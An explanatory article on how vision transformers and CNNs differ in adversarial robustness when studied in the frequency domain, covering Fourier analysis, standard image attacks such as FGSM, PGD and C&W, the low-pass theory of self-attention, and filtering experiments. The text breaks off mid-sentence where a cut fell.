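# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers in the frequency domain

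## Background: image frequencies, vision transformers and adversarial attacks

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. An image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories, can be fooled by changes too small for a person to notice. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and mixes the tokens using self-attention. Since 2020, ViTs have competed with the older convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small learned filters at every position in an image. Researchers have disagreed about which of the two is easier to fool.

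Most of that research describes an attack by the pixels it changes. An image can also be described equivalently as a sum of waves, usually called its frequency domain description. Low frequencies are slow changes across the image, such as broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies are fast changes, such as fine texture, sharp edges and noise. Researchers can use this description to study which frequencies an attack does its damage in, and whether ViTs and CNNs are weak at the same ones.

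### Images as sums of waves

Take a greyscale image with $M$ rows and $N$ columns, and write $x(m,n)$ for the brightness of the pixel in row $m$ and column $n$. Its two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform (DFT), in the notation of Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, is

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x(m,n)\,e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)},$$

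where $j$ is the square root of −1. For every pair $(u,v)$ the formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, with a wave that completes $u$ cycles from top to bottom and $v$ cycles from left to right, and adds up the products. The sum is large when the image contains a lot of that wave. It is a complex number, so it has a size and an angle:

$$F(u,v)=|F(u,v)|\,e^{j\phi(u,v)}.$$

The size $|F(u,v)|$ is the magnitude, the strength of the wave. The angle $\phi(u,v)$ is the phase, which fixes where the peaks of the wave lie. The full list of these numbers is the spectrum of the image, and the inverse transform rebuilds the picture from it exactly:

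$$x(m,n)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v}|F(u,v)|\,e^{j\left[\phi(u,v)+2\pi\left(um/M+vn/N\right)\right]},$$

where the sum runs over every pair $(u,v)$. Each wave enters with its own strength, shifted by its own phase.

A greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 brightness values and 50,176 frequency terms. A colour image gets one transform for each of its three colour channels.

The row of four pixels (10, 12, 10, 12) shows the separate effects of magnitude and phase. At frequency 0 the wave is constant, so its term is the sum of the pixels, 44, which is four times the mean brightness of 11. The fastest wave that four pixels can hold alternates between +1 and −1, and its term is 10 − 12 + 10 − 12 = −4. The other two terms are zero. A negative number has a positive magnitude and a phase of π, so the fastest wave has magnitude 4 and phase π. Changing that phase to 0 turns −4 into +4, and the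 inverse transform then gives (12, 10, 12, 10). The bright and dark stripes have swapped places, with every magnitude unchanged. Halving the magnitude of the fastest wave and keeping its original phase instead gives (10.5, 11.5, 10.5, 11.5), where the stripes stay in place but have half the contrast.

Because pixel values are real numbers, most frequency terms in an image come in pairs with equal magnitudes and opposite phases. Any edit to one term in a pair needs a matching edit to the other, or the inverse transform returns complex numbers, which a screen can't show. The fastest term in the example is paired with itself, so its phase can only be 0 or π. The pairing also means that a large index can represent a slow wave. In a row of 224 pixels, index 223 is paired with index 1 and is just as slow. Researchers usually rearrange the spectrum so that the low frequencies are in the middle and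 the high ones are towards the corners.

With the spectrum arranged this way, a low-pass filter is simple to build. Chen and colleagues keep every term inside a circle around the centre, set the rest to zero and transform back, which leaves a blurred picture. A high-pass filter keeps the terms outside the circle instead. No mathematical rule separates low frequencies from high ones, so each study chooses its own cutoff. Ten cycles across the image is a fairly high frequency in a 32-pixel picture but a low one in a 224-pixel picture, so bands from datasets with different image sizes are not directly comparable.

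Some of the experiments use a relative of the DFT, the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The DCT builds the image from cosines only, and each coefficient is a signed real number with no separate phase. For the row (10, 12, 10, 12) the unscaled DCT coefficients are about 44, −1.08, 0 and −2.61; for the row with its stripes swapped they are 44, 1.08, 0 and 2.61. The signs now encode the position of the stripes, and a pattern that was one wave in the DFT is spread over two coefficients. The DFT treats the image as if it repeated like a tile, with a jump wherever the right edge meets the left, while the DCT treats it as if it were mirrored at each edge, which avoids the jump. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) filters perturbations with the DCT. Either transform can remove a band of frequencies, but an experiment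 that changes phase while holding magnitude fixed needs the DFT.

### From patches to a label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard ViT. If the input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and the patches are 16 pixels wide, the model cuts the image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a token, and the model puts an extra class token at the front of the sequence. It then adds a learned position vector to every token, because the operations that follow would otherwise have no information about where a patch came from.

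The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, twelve of them in the "Base" size (ViT-B/16, with about 86 million parameters). Each layer begins with self-attention, which computes three vectors from every token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares each token's query with all 197 keys, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses these weights to average the values. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. The layer adds their combined output to the old token, and a small two-layer network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, a classification head reads the class token and produces a score, called a logit, for each category. The category with the highest logit becomes the label.

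Averaging tends to smooth out differences between tokens, and this is the starting point for the argument that self-attention acts as a low-pass filter.

A CNN, by contrast, starts locally. A typical filter covers three by three neighbouring pixels, the network slides it across the whole image, and a wider view builds up only over many layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that locality and the two-dimensional layout of the image are built into every CNN layer, whereas self-attention in a ViT is global from the first layer, and the model has to learn from data how patches relate in space. Because of this, their ViTs ended a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size (ResNet is the CNN family that most of these comparisons use) when trained only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. With 14 to 300 million training images, the ViTs caught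 up, and the best reached 88.55% on ImageNet, roughly level with the best CNN of the time. Robustness comparisons are therefore harder to interpret, because an off-the-shelf ViT and CNN often differ in training data as well as in architecture.

Two ViT variants recur in the experiments. DeiT, from *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), keeps the ViT architecture but adapts the training to smaller datasets. It can also add a token through which the model learns to imitate a teacher network, preferably a CNN. Swin, from *Swin Transformer* (2021), restricts self-attention to small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders.

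### Adversarial perturbations and how attackers find them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for test images with an imperceptible, deliberately chosen change that alters a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines them in much the same way, as natural-looking inputs made by applying small, well-crafted perturbations to real ones so that the model gives the wrong output. The perturbation, usually written $\delta$, is the difference between the adversarial image and the original.

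Two distances are commonly used to measure how small a change to an image is. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value in the image. The L2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. Many studies on small images use an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon=8/255$, which lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. An L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both distances in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but warned that no such distance perfectly measures what people see.

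In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its parameters, and can therefore compute how each pixel affects the output. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another. This works surprisingly often. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* reported that examples computed for one network also misled networks with different numbers of layers or different training images.

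Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the explanation that led to the first fast attack. Consider a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have an average size of $m$. Shift every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign and the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input has changed by more than $\epsilon$. A 224-pixel colour image has 150,528 inputs. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

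$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM takes one step, changing each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in that direction. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an early network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images when $\epsilon$ was large, at a quarter of the brightness range.

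One large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many small ones:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $S$ is the set of perturbations within the limit. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed point. For an L-infinity limit, it clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the limit. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD is still a default, and *Adversarial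 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark for testing defences.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W) turns the problem around. PGD fixes how far the image may move and looks for the most damage; C&W looks for the shortest move that does the damage, by minimising

$$\|\delta\|_p+c\cdot f(x+\delta),$$

where $f$ is a function of the logits that falls to zero or below exactly when the model gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate. Too small, and the attack rarely succeeds; too large, and the perturbation is bigger than it has to be, so Carlini and Wagner search for a good value separately for each image. They used the method to break defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded on every image. The same kind of objective, distance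 plus weighted loss, reappears in the attack on phase, where the optimiser changes the angles of the waves and leaves the pixels to follow. FGSM, PGD and C&W in their usual form are all pixel attacks: they add the perturbation directly to the pixel values.

As that episode illustrates, attacks can prove that a model is weak but not that it is robust, since an attack may fail only because it is poor. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its loss. When a model is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant restores the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions, so PGD can work again.

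Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. FAB is also gradient-based, while Square Attack uses no gradients and instead queries the model many times. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robustness than the original papers had claimed in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop was more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the usual way to measure robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack. It covered more than 120 defences when *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used it.

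Adversarial training is the main defence in this literature, and it puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

At each step of adversarial training, an attack such as PGD searches for the perturbation that most increases the current model's loss (the inner maximum), and training then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images (the outer minimum). Madry et al.'s best model in 2017 classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs in ten categories. Although this accuracy is modest, Croce and Hein counted the approach three years later among the few that nobody had defeated. Much of the evidence on ViTs, however, concerns models without adversarial training, whose accuracy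 standard attacks can reduce to zero. Comparisons between such models therefore mostly measure how strong an attack must be before they fail.

### Measuring success and distortion

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that it misclassifies. The two add up to 100% if the attacker tries every test image, but many studies attack only the images that the model classified correctly beforehand. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly without an attack and 20 under attack, its robust accuracy is 20%. The attack success rate is 75% if one counts only the 80 images and 80% if one counts all 100, so success rates from different papers may not be directly comparable.

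Neither number means much without the size of the perturbation. An L-infinity limit serves well enough while all attacks change pixels, but a change of phase is an angle, and no fixed rule converts angles into grey levels. Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore compared their attacks by the damage to the finished image, which they measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 255,

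$$\text{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMSE}},$$

in decibels (dB), where RMSE is the root-mean-square error: square the change in every pixel, average, and take the square root. Higher PSNR means that the attacked image is closer to the original. At 40 dB the error is about 2.55 grey levels out of 255, at 50 dB about 0.81. A perturbation that moves every pixel by the full 8 levels of the limit mentioned above comes out at about 30 dB. These are averages, and 40 dB could equally mean that one pixel in a hundred has changed by 25.5 levels and the others not at all.

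For work on frequencies PSNR has a useful property, which follows from Parseval's theorem. If $e(m,n)$ is the error at each pixel and $E(u,v)$ its Fourier transform, then

$$\sum_{m,n}|e(m,n)|^2=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{u,v}|E(u,v)|^2.$$

The left side, divided by the number of pixels, is the mean squared error on which PSNR depends. The right side weights every frequency equally, so an attacker's perturbation with a given squared error has the same PSNR whether it is a slow wave or a fast one. In the four-pixel row, swapping the stripes changes the pixels by (2, −2, 2, −2), which is entirely at the fastest frequency, while brightening the whole row changes them by (2, 2, 2, 2), which is entirely at frequency 0. Both errors have a sum of squares of 16 and a PSNR of about 42 dB.

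People are more sensitive to some frequencies than others, so when two images have equal PSNR, one can still look more damaged than the other. Kim and colleagues repeated their comparisons with three other image quality measures designed to follow human perception more closely, and report similar trends.

### The dispute over ViTs and CNNs

By 2022, studies disagreed about whether ViTs are more robust than CNNs. Shao and colleagues tested publicly available models with white-box and transfer attacks and concluded that ViTs withstand them better, in part because the features ViTs learn contain fewer high-frequency patterns. Kim and colleagues cite other groups that found the two about equally vulnerable, including one that trained both kinds of model in the same way.

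Kim and colleagues suspected that tests using standard pixel attacks favour ViTs over CNNs, whatever the ViTs' overall robustness. These attacks tend to put much of their perturbation into high frequencies, and earlier studies had found that CNNs depend on high frequencies more than ViTs do. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues have since reported that, on small images, the harmful part of an attack lay in the middle and high frequencies for CNNs and in the low and middle frequencies for ViTs.

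The question is whether ViTs resist attacks better than CNNs in general, or only attacks at certain frequencies. If the advantage is general, it should remain when the attacker may change only the low frequencies of an image, or only the phases of its waves. If it depends on which frequencies the usual attacks change, it should shrink under those conditions, and perhaps reverse.

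## Which image frequencies vision transformers keep and use

Whether ViTs resist only certain kinds of attack depends partly on how they process clean images. A network can weaken some frequencies as an image passes through its layers, and can base its decisions on some frequencies more than others. The best-known theory in this area concerns the weakening.

### The low-pass theorem

In *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022) investigated why adding layers to a ViT soon stops improving its performance. Earlier researchers had found that a 32-layer ViT did worse than a 24-layer one, and that the tokens in deep layers became nearly alike.

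Attention averages every coordinate of the tokens in the same way, so it is enough to follow one number per token. Let $z$ be the list of these $n$ numbers and $\mathbf 1$ a column of $n$ ones. Wang and colleagues split $z$ into its mean and everything else:

$$\mathcal{DC}[z]=\frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{T}z,\qquad \mathcal{HC}[z]=z-\mathcal{DC}[z].$$

DC stands for "direct current", an engineer's name for a constant signal, and HC is their "high-frequency component". They then define an operation $f$ as a low-pass filter if, for every $z$,

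$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\|\mathcal{HC}[f^{t}(z)]\|_2}{\|\mathcal{DC}[f^{t}(z)]\|_2}=0,$$

where $f^t$ means applying $f$ a total of $t$ times. This differs from the everyday sense of the term. The circular mask described earlier removes high frequencies in a single pass and keeps a whole band of low ones. A low-pass filter in Wang and colleagues' sense only has to win eventually, and what it leaves in the end is the mean alone.

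They prove that every attention matrix $A$ produced by softmax is such a filter, whatever the queries and keys. The proof uses only the facts that softmax makes the weights positive and makes each row sum to one. Because each row sums to one, $A$ leaves a constant list of tokens unchanged ($A\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1$). The constant pattern is therefore an eigenvector, a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its scaling factor, or eigenvalue, is 1. Because every entry of $A$ is positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that all other eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Applying $A$ repeatedly therefore shrinks every other pattern towards zero. In the limit, all tokens hold the same number, a weighted average of the original ones.

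Two tokens are enough to see this happen. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

and give the tokens the values 10 and 20. The first becomes 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 and the second 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16. A second application gives 13.9 and 14.8. The difference has gone from 10 to 3 to 0.9, shrinking to 0.3 of its size at each step, and 0.3 is the other eigenvalue of this matrix. Both tokens are heading for about 14.29, which is four sevenths of the first original value plus three sevenths of the second.

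The words "for every $z$" are slightly too strong. If the tokens start at 3 and −4, they become 0.9 and −1.2, then 0.27 and −0.36. Their mean and difference shrink at the same rate, so the ratio in the definition never changes. The published proof doesn't cover this case because one step uses the original tokens where it should use the filtered ones. This hardly matters in practice, since it happens only when the weighted average of the starting tokens is exactly zero, and even then the difference between them shrinks to zero.

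### One layer and the limit

A more serious restriction is that the theorem describes what happens when an attention matrix is applied endlessly. A single application can increase the variation between tokens. Suppose four tokens have the values 1, 1, 1 and 0. Two tokens are updated with 97% of the attention weight on the fourth token, and the other two with 97% on the first. In each case, the remaining three tokens get 1% each. The new values are 0.03, 0.03, 0.99 and 0.99. The ratio of $\mathcal{HC}$ to $\mathcal{DC}$ rises from 0.58 to 0.94 because two tokens now have values near 0, where only one did before. If the model kept reapplying the same matrix, the four values would still converge.

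Real ViTs compute a new attention matrix in every layer. Wang and colleagues cover this case in a corollary. The product of several such matrices also has positive entries and rows that sum to one, so the theorem applies to it too. Under their definition, this means the differences vanish if the whole stack of layers is repeated endlessly. The corollary doesn't quantify how much variation is left after twelve layers. If all attention weights stay at or above a fixed positive minimum, every layer shrinks the gap between the largest and smallest values by at least a fixed fraction, but that fraction may be tiny.

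For a single layer they prove a bound instead. Write $X$ for the matrix of all tokens, $W_V$ for the matrix that computes the values, and $\alpha$ for the largest attention score in absolute terms. Then

$$\|\mathcal{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)]\|_F\le\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\;\|\mathcal{HC}[X]\|_F,$$

where $\mathrm{SA}$ is self-attention, $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $\|W_V\|_2$ is the most by which $W_V$ can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1. With 197 tokens and a largest score of 3 it is about 11.5, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if $W_V$ scales every vector down to less than about 0.09 of its length. The bound is also loose. When all scores are zero, attention is a plain average that wipes out every difference in one step, yet the square root is 1 and the bound promises nothing beyond what $W_V$ does.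 Any guarantee for one layer therefore comes from small value weights and not from the averaging.

### What the rest of the layer changes

Wang and colleagues extend the bound to the other parts of a ViT layer. Using $H$ heads multiplies the bound's factor by $H$ and by the size of the matrix that combines their outputs, which may slow the loss of variation. A residual connection, which adds the old tokens back to the attention output, changes the factor from $r$ to $1+r$. This is always above 1, so the bound no longer implies that variation shrinks. The feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, multiplies the factor by the most that the network can stretch the distance between two inputs.

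They still conclude that these parts only delay the outcome, because they think each part amplifies the mean and the rest of the signal equally. The two-token example partly supports this. Adding the old values, 10 and 20, to the attention outputs, 13 and 16, gives 23 and 36. The difference between the tokens grows from 10 to 13, but the mean nearly doubles, from 15 to 29.5, so the difference falls from 67% of the mean to 44%. The smoothing is weaker than without the residual connection, and the tokens become more similar only relative to their mean.

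But the value weights can also be negative. If the layer multiplies the attention output by −0.5 before adding it, the tokens become 3.5 and 12. Their difference is now 8.5 and their mean 7.75, so the difference has risen from 67% to 110% of the mean. Subtracting an average from the original is a standard way to build a high-pass filter, and a residual connection lets the network do this. Although the attention matrix is low-pass in the theorem's sense, the layer as a whole may not be, so whether trained layers smooth or sharpen has to be tested empirically.

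Wang and colleagues removed the residual connections and feed-forward networks from a trained 12-layer DeiT and found that the variation between tokens fell exponentially with depth, as their theory predicts. This is weak evidence about working models, since they note that a ViT without these parts could not have been trained. Their measurements on complete 12-layer and 24-layer DeiT models are more relevant. In these models, the share of the high-frequency component $\mathcal{HC}$ also dropped quickly in the deeper layers, and faster in the 24-layer model.

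### Token frequencies are not pixel frequencies

The frequencies in the theorem describe how values change from token to token, and each token stands for a patch of 16 by 16 pixels. A grid of 14 by 14 tokens can hold at most 7 cycles across the image, because one full cycle needs at least two patches, while the pixels of the same image can hold up to 112. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a ViT blurs the picture, although most discussions of robustness read it that way.

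What happens to the faster waves follows from a short calculation. In one dimension, the pixel at offset $p$ inside patch $i$ has position $16i+p$. A wave with $k$ cycles across 224 pixels takes the value

$$e^{j2\pi k(16i+p)/224}=e^{j2\pi ki/14}\,e^{j2\pi kp/224}$$

at that pixel. The second factor is the same in every patch. The linear map that creates the tokens turns it into a fixed number for each coordinate, and only the first factor varies from one token to the next. Adding 14 to $k$ leaves the first factor as it was. Waves of 1, 15 and 29 cycles therefore all vary across the tokens as a single slow cycle, and they differ only in what they write into the contents of each token.

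Waves with 14, 28 and so on up to 112 cycles across the picture look the same in every patch. The 112-cycle wave is the finest the image can hold, with stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel. Apart from the position vectors, all tokens are then equal, and averaging equal tokens changes nothing. A gentle shading with one cycle across the picture makes the tokens differ, and repeated attention removes that difference. For these two patterns, the theorem therefore predicts that attention keeps the fine stripes and removes the broad shading, which is the opposite of what a blur does.

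Natural texture seldom covers a whole photograph so evenly. If only one corner contains grass, the tokens there differ from the others, and averaging spreads the information about grass over the image. The model first loses the location of the texture, and may well still retain that texture is present. Also, $\mathcal{HC}$ contains everything except the mean, so even the slowest wave across the token grid is "high-frequency" in the theorem.

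Whether ViTs neglect fine pixel detail depends on the learned linear map, which may pass or suppress any wave within a patch, and on how later layers process its output. The theorem alone therefore gives no reason to expect this neglect.

### Measurements inside trained models

Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured how each component of a network filters the feature map, which is the grid of tokens in a ViT and the grid of filter outputs in a CNN. They took the Fourier transform of the map after each component and compared the log amplitude at the highest frequency the grid can hold with the log amplitude at frequency zero. In a ViT on ImageNet, self-attention almost always lowered the relative amplitude of the highest frequency, and the feed-forward networks raised it again. In ResNet, the convolutions raised it. Park and Kim therefore called self-attention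 a low-pass filter and convolution a high-pass filter.

The exception was the early part of the ViT, where self-attention increased the high frequencies, as a convolution does. This fits the four-token example, in which applying attention once sharpened the differences, and it shows that the theorem does not require every layer to smooth.

Park and Kim also measured how much the values in a feature map vary in absolute terms. Self-attention tended to reduce this variance and the feed-forward networks tended to increase it, but it generally grew with depth over the whole network. As in the residual connection example, the high frequencies shrink relative to the mean, even though the tokens may be moving further apart.

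Their comparison with CNNs needs care because the highest frequency in each network's feature maps depends on the size of its grid. For a ViT with 14 by 14 tokens, the highest frequency is 7 cycles across the image. For the first stages of a standard ResNet, which have a 56 by 56 grid for the same image, it is 28 cycles. The two curves show that the architectures treat their own feature maps differently, but not that they do so at the same image frequencies.

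A later study found the same general decline. Lee, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer*, report that the relative amplitude of high token frequencies falls with depth, more slowly in the early layers, where tokens attend mainly to their neighbours. Their purpose was to make ViTs cheaper by discarding tokens, and to choose which ones, they split each attention matrix into two parts:

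$$A^{LP}=\frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{T},\qquad A^{HP}=A-A^{LP}.$$

The mean part $A^{LP}$ gives every token the average of all tokens. The rows of the remainder $A^{HP}$ sum to zero, so its output depends only on differences between tokens. In the two-token example, the mean part turns 10 and 20 into 15 and 15, and the remainder adds −2 and +1, giving 13 and 16. Because −2 and +1 do not cancel, the remainder also lowers the mean slightly, from 15 to 14.5.

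Wang and colleagues used the same split in 2022 in AttnScale, a method that lets each head learn how strongly to weight the remainder. Training increased the remainder's weight, most of all in deep layers, so the model smoothed less than it would with ordinary attention. The accuracy of a 12-layer DeiT on ImageNet rose from 79.8% to 80.7%.

Lee and colleagues used the remainder to rank tokens by their column averages in $A^{HP}$. They called the top quarter "high-frequency tokens" and the bottom quarter "low-frequency tokens", then added random noise to each group in turn. Noise on the high-frequency tokens reduced accuracy more, averaged over ten trials. They infer that attention tends to remove the information the model most needs.

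That inference is weaker than it looks, because the experiment can't separate the effect of a token's frequency content from the effect of the attention it receives. Each entry of $A^{HP}$ is an attention weight minus the constant $1/n$, and subtracting a constant does not change a ranking. The "high-frequency tokens" are therefore the ones that receive the most attention on average, so noise on them should do more harm whatever their frequency content. Lee and colleagues found that these tokens do contain more high-frequency signal than the others in every layer except the first, where the order is reversed.

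Most of the final smoothing may happen in the last layer. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) visualised which patches activate individual features in a ViT-B/16. One feature in a middle layer responded to nearly every patch of gravel in a photograph but to none of the patches showing a lizard on the gravel. Such maps stayed local until the last layer, where they became nearly uniform. To test this, Ghiasi and colleagues took the classification head, which had been trained only on the class token, and applied it unchanged to the last layer's patch tokens. Almost any of them could be used to classify the whole image. A single patch token gave 75.75% accuracy on average, and the best position gave 80.16%, compared with 84.20% for the class token.

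This model's tokens do end up nearly alike, as the theorem predicts in the limit, but most of the change happens in one step at the end, much as a CNN pools its feature map before classifying. The first eleven layers preserve information about what is where in the image. A gradual fall in relative amplitude is consistent with this, because weakened differences between tokens can still carry information.

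### Tests on filtered and noisy images

Researchers learn which image frequencies a model uses by altering the input images and measuring its accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) applied low-pass and high-pass filters of varying width to unattacked photographs. The photographs came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and use the ImageNet categories.

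As the low-pass filter removed more of the high frequencies, the accuracy of the CNNs fell more sharply than that of the ViTs. The clearest case is a pair of models whose order reversed. On the unfiltered photographs a ResNet-50 with extra training data scored 96.3% and ViT-L/16 89.3%. The ResNet stayed ahead while the filter was wide, but once only a narrow band of low frequencies was left, the ViT was more accurate. With the high-pass filter, which takes away the low frequencies, the ViTs fell most steeply. Benz and colleagues concluded that ViTs rely more on low frequencies and CNNs more on high ones. (One sentence in their analysis has CNNs leaning towards low frequencies, but this must be a slip, as it contradicts both their data and their conclusion.)

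Benz and colleagues also tested MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts the image into patches like a ViT but mixes them with fixed learned weights instead of self-attention. Its accuracy curves resembled those of the CNNs more than those of the ViTs. Since both designs use patches, patches alone can't explain the preference for low frequencies, and self-attention remains a plausible cause. However, the models were trained on different images. The main ViTs were trained on ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than ordinary ImageNet, and the Mixers on ordinary ImageNet. Some ResNets were trained only on ordinary ImageNet, and others also on a very large set of photographs with hashtags. Benz and colleagues say that with publicly available models it is nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture.

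*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (Bai, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) removed part of this difficulty by comparing a ViT-B with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images). On unfiltered ImageNet validation images, the ViT was the most accurate, at 82.0% against 79.8% for ResNet-50 and 81.6% for ResNet-101. It also led on low-pass filtered images but fell behind both ResNets on high-pass filtered ones. Ghiasi and colleagues likewise found that ViTs perform well when high frequencies are missing and depend on them far less than CNNs do.

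There is a problem with the filter as Bai and colleagues print it. With the low frequencies in the middle of the spectrum, their low-pass mask of size $S$ keeps the term at row $i$ and column $j$ if

$$\min\left(\left|i-\tfrac{H}{2}\right|,\left|j-\tfrac{W}{2}\right|\right)\le\tfrac{S}{2},$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image. The minimum is small as soon as either distance is small. The mask therefore has the shape of a cross, and its arms run to the edges of the spectrum. A square around the centre would need the maximum. For a 224-pixel image and $S=10$, the square contains 121 terms, about 0.24% of the spectrum, and the cross 4,807, or 9.6%. The difference is more than one of quantity, because the arms of the cross contain the finest horizontal and vertical stripes that the image can hold. The high-pass formula has the same fault. As printed, with $S=10$, it keeps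 just 81 terms in the four corners of the spectrum, where the maximum would keep a frame of 3,951 terms all the way round.

This is probably a misprint, but the formula alone doesn't show what the experiments used. If they used the cross, the "low-frequency" images contained a good deal of sharp detail, and the filter sizes aren't comparable with those in other studies. The ranking of the models would still be meaningful, because every model was tested on the same filtered images, and it agrees with what Benz and colleagues found with their own filters.

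Other comparisons in the study, including one on distillation from a teacher network, suggest that the weakness at high frequencies is not a fixed property of self-attention. When the teacher was a CNN, RegNetY-16GF, the ViT's accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.0% to 83.6%, mainly because it used high frequencies better. When the teacher was a transformer, Swin-B, a ViT with the same architecture reached 82.8% and improved less on high-pass filtered images.

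Changes to the architecture had a similar effect. Bai and colleagues tested Swin-B, Twins-SVT-L and ConViT-B, which are close to ViT-B in size. Swin and Twins process the image at several scales, and ConViT biases self-attention towards acting like a convolution. All three matched ViT-B on low-pass filtered images and beat it on high-pass filtered ones. Their accuracies on ordinary images were 83.5%, 83.7% and 82.3% respectively. Results for a plain ViT therefore may not hold for these variants, even though they all use self-attention.

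Data augmentation shifted the balance too, and in both directions. Without strong augmentation, ViT-B reached only 76.7%. Bai and colleagues then added one technique at a time:

| Augmentation | What it does | Accuracy on ordinary images | Rank on low-pass filtered images | Rank on high-pass filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | Replaces a region with a piece of another image | 80.8% | 1 | 3 |
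| Mixup | Blends two images | 79.9% | 2 | 2 |
| RandAugment | Applies randomly chosen transformations | 78.8% | 3 | 1 |

The technique that helped most on ordinary images helped least at high frequencies. Supervised pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet also improved the use of high frequencies, and SimMIM, which trains the model to fill in hidden parts of images, improved it more. Two ViTs with the same architecture can evidently differ in the frequencies they use, so comparing one ViT with one CNN reveals little about the architectures unless both were trained the same way. Bai and colleagues then designed HAT, a training method that strengthens the use of high frequencies.

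Filtering takes information away, and it takes away a great deal at once. Adding noise leaves the original picture in place. Park and Kim generated random noise, kept only a narrow band of its frequencies and added the result to the image:

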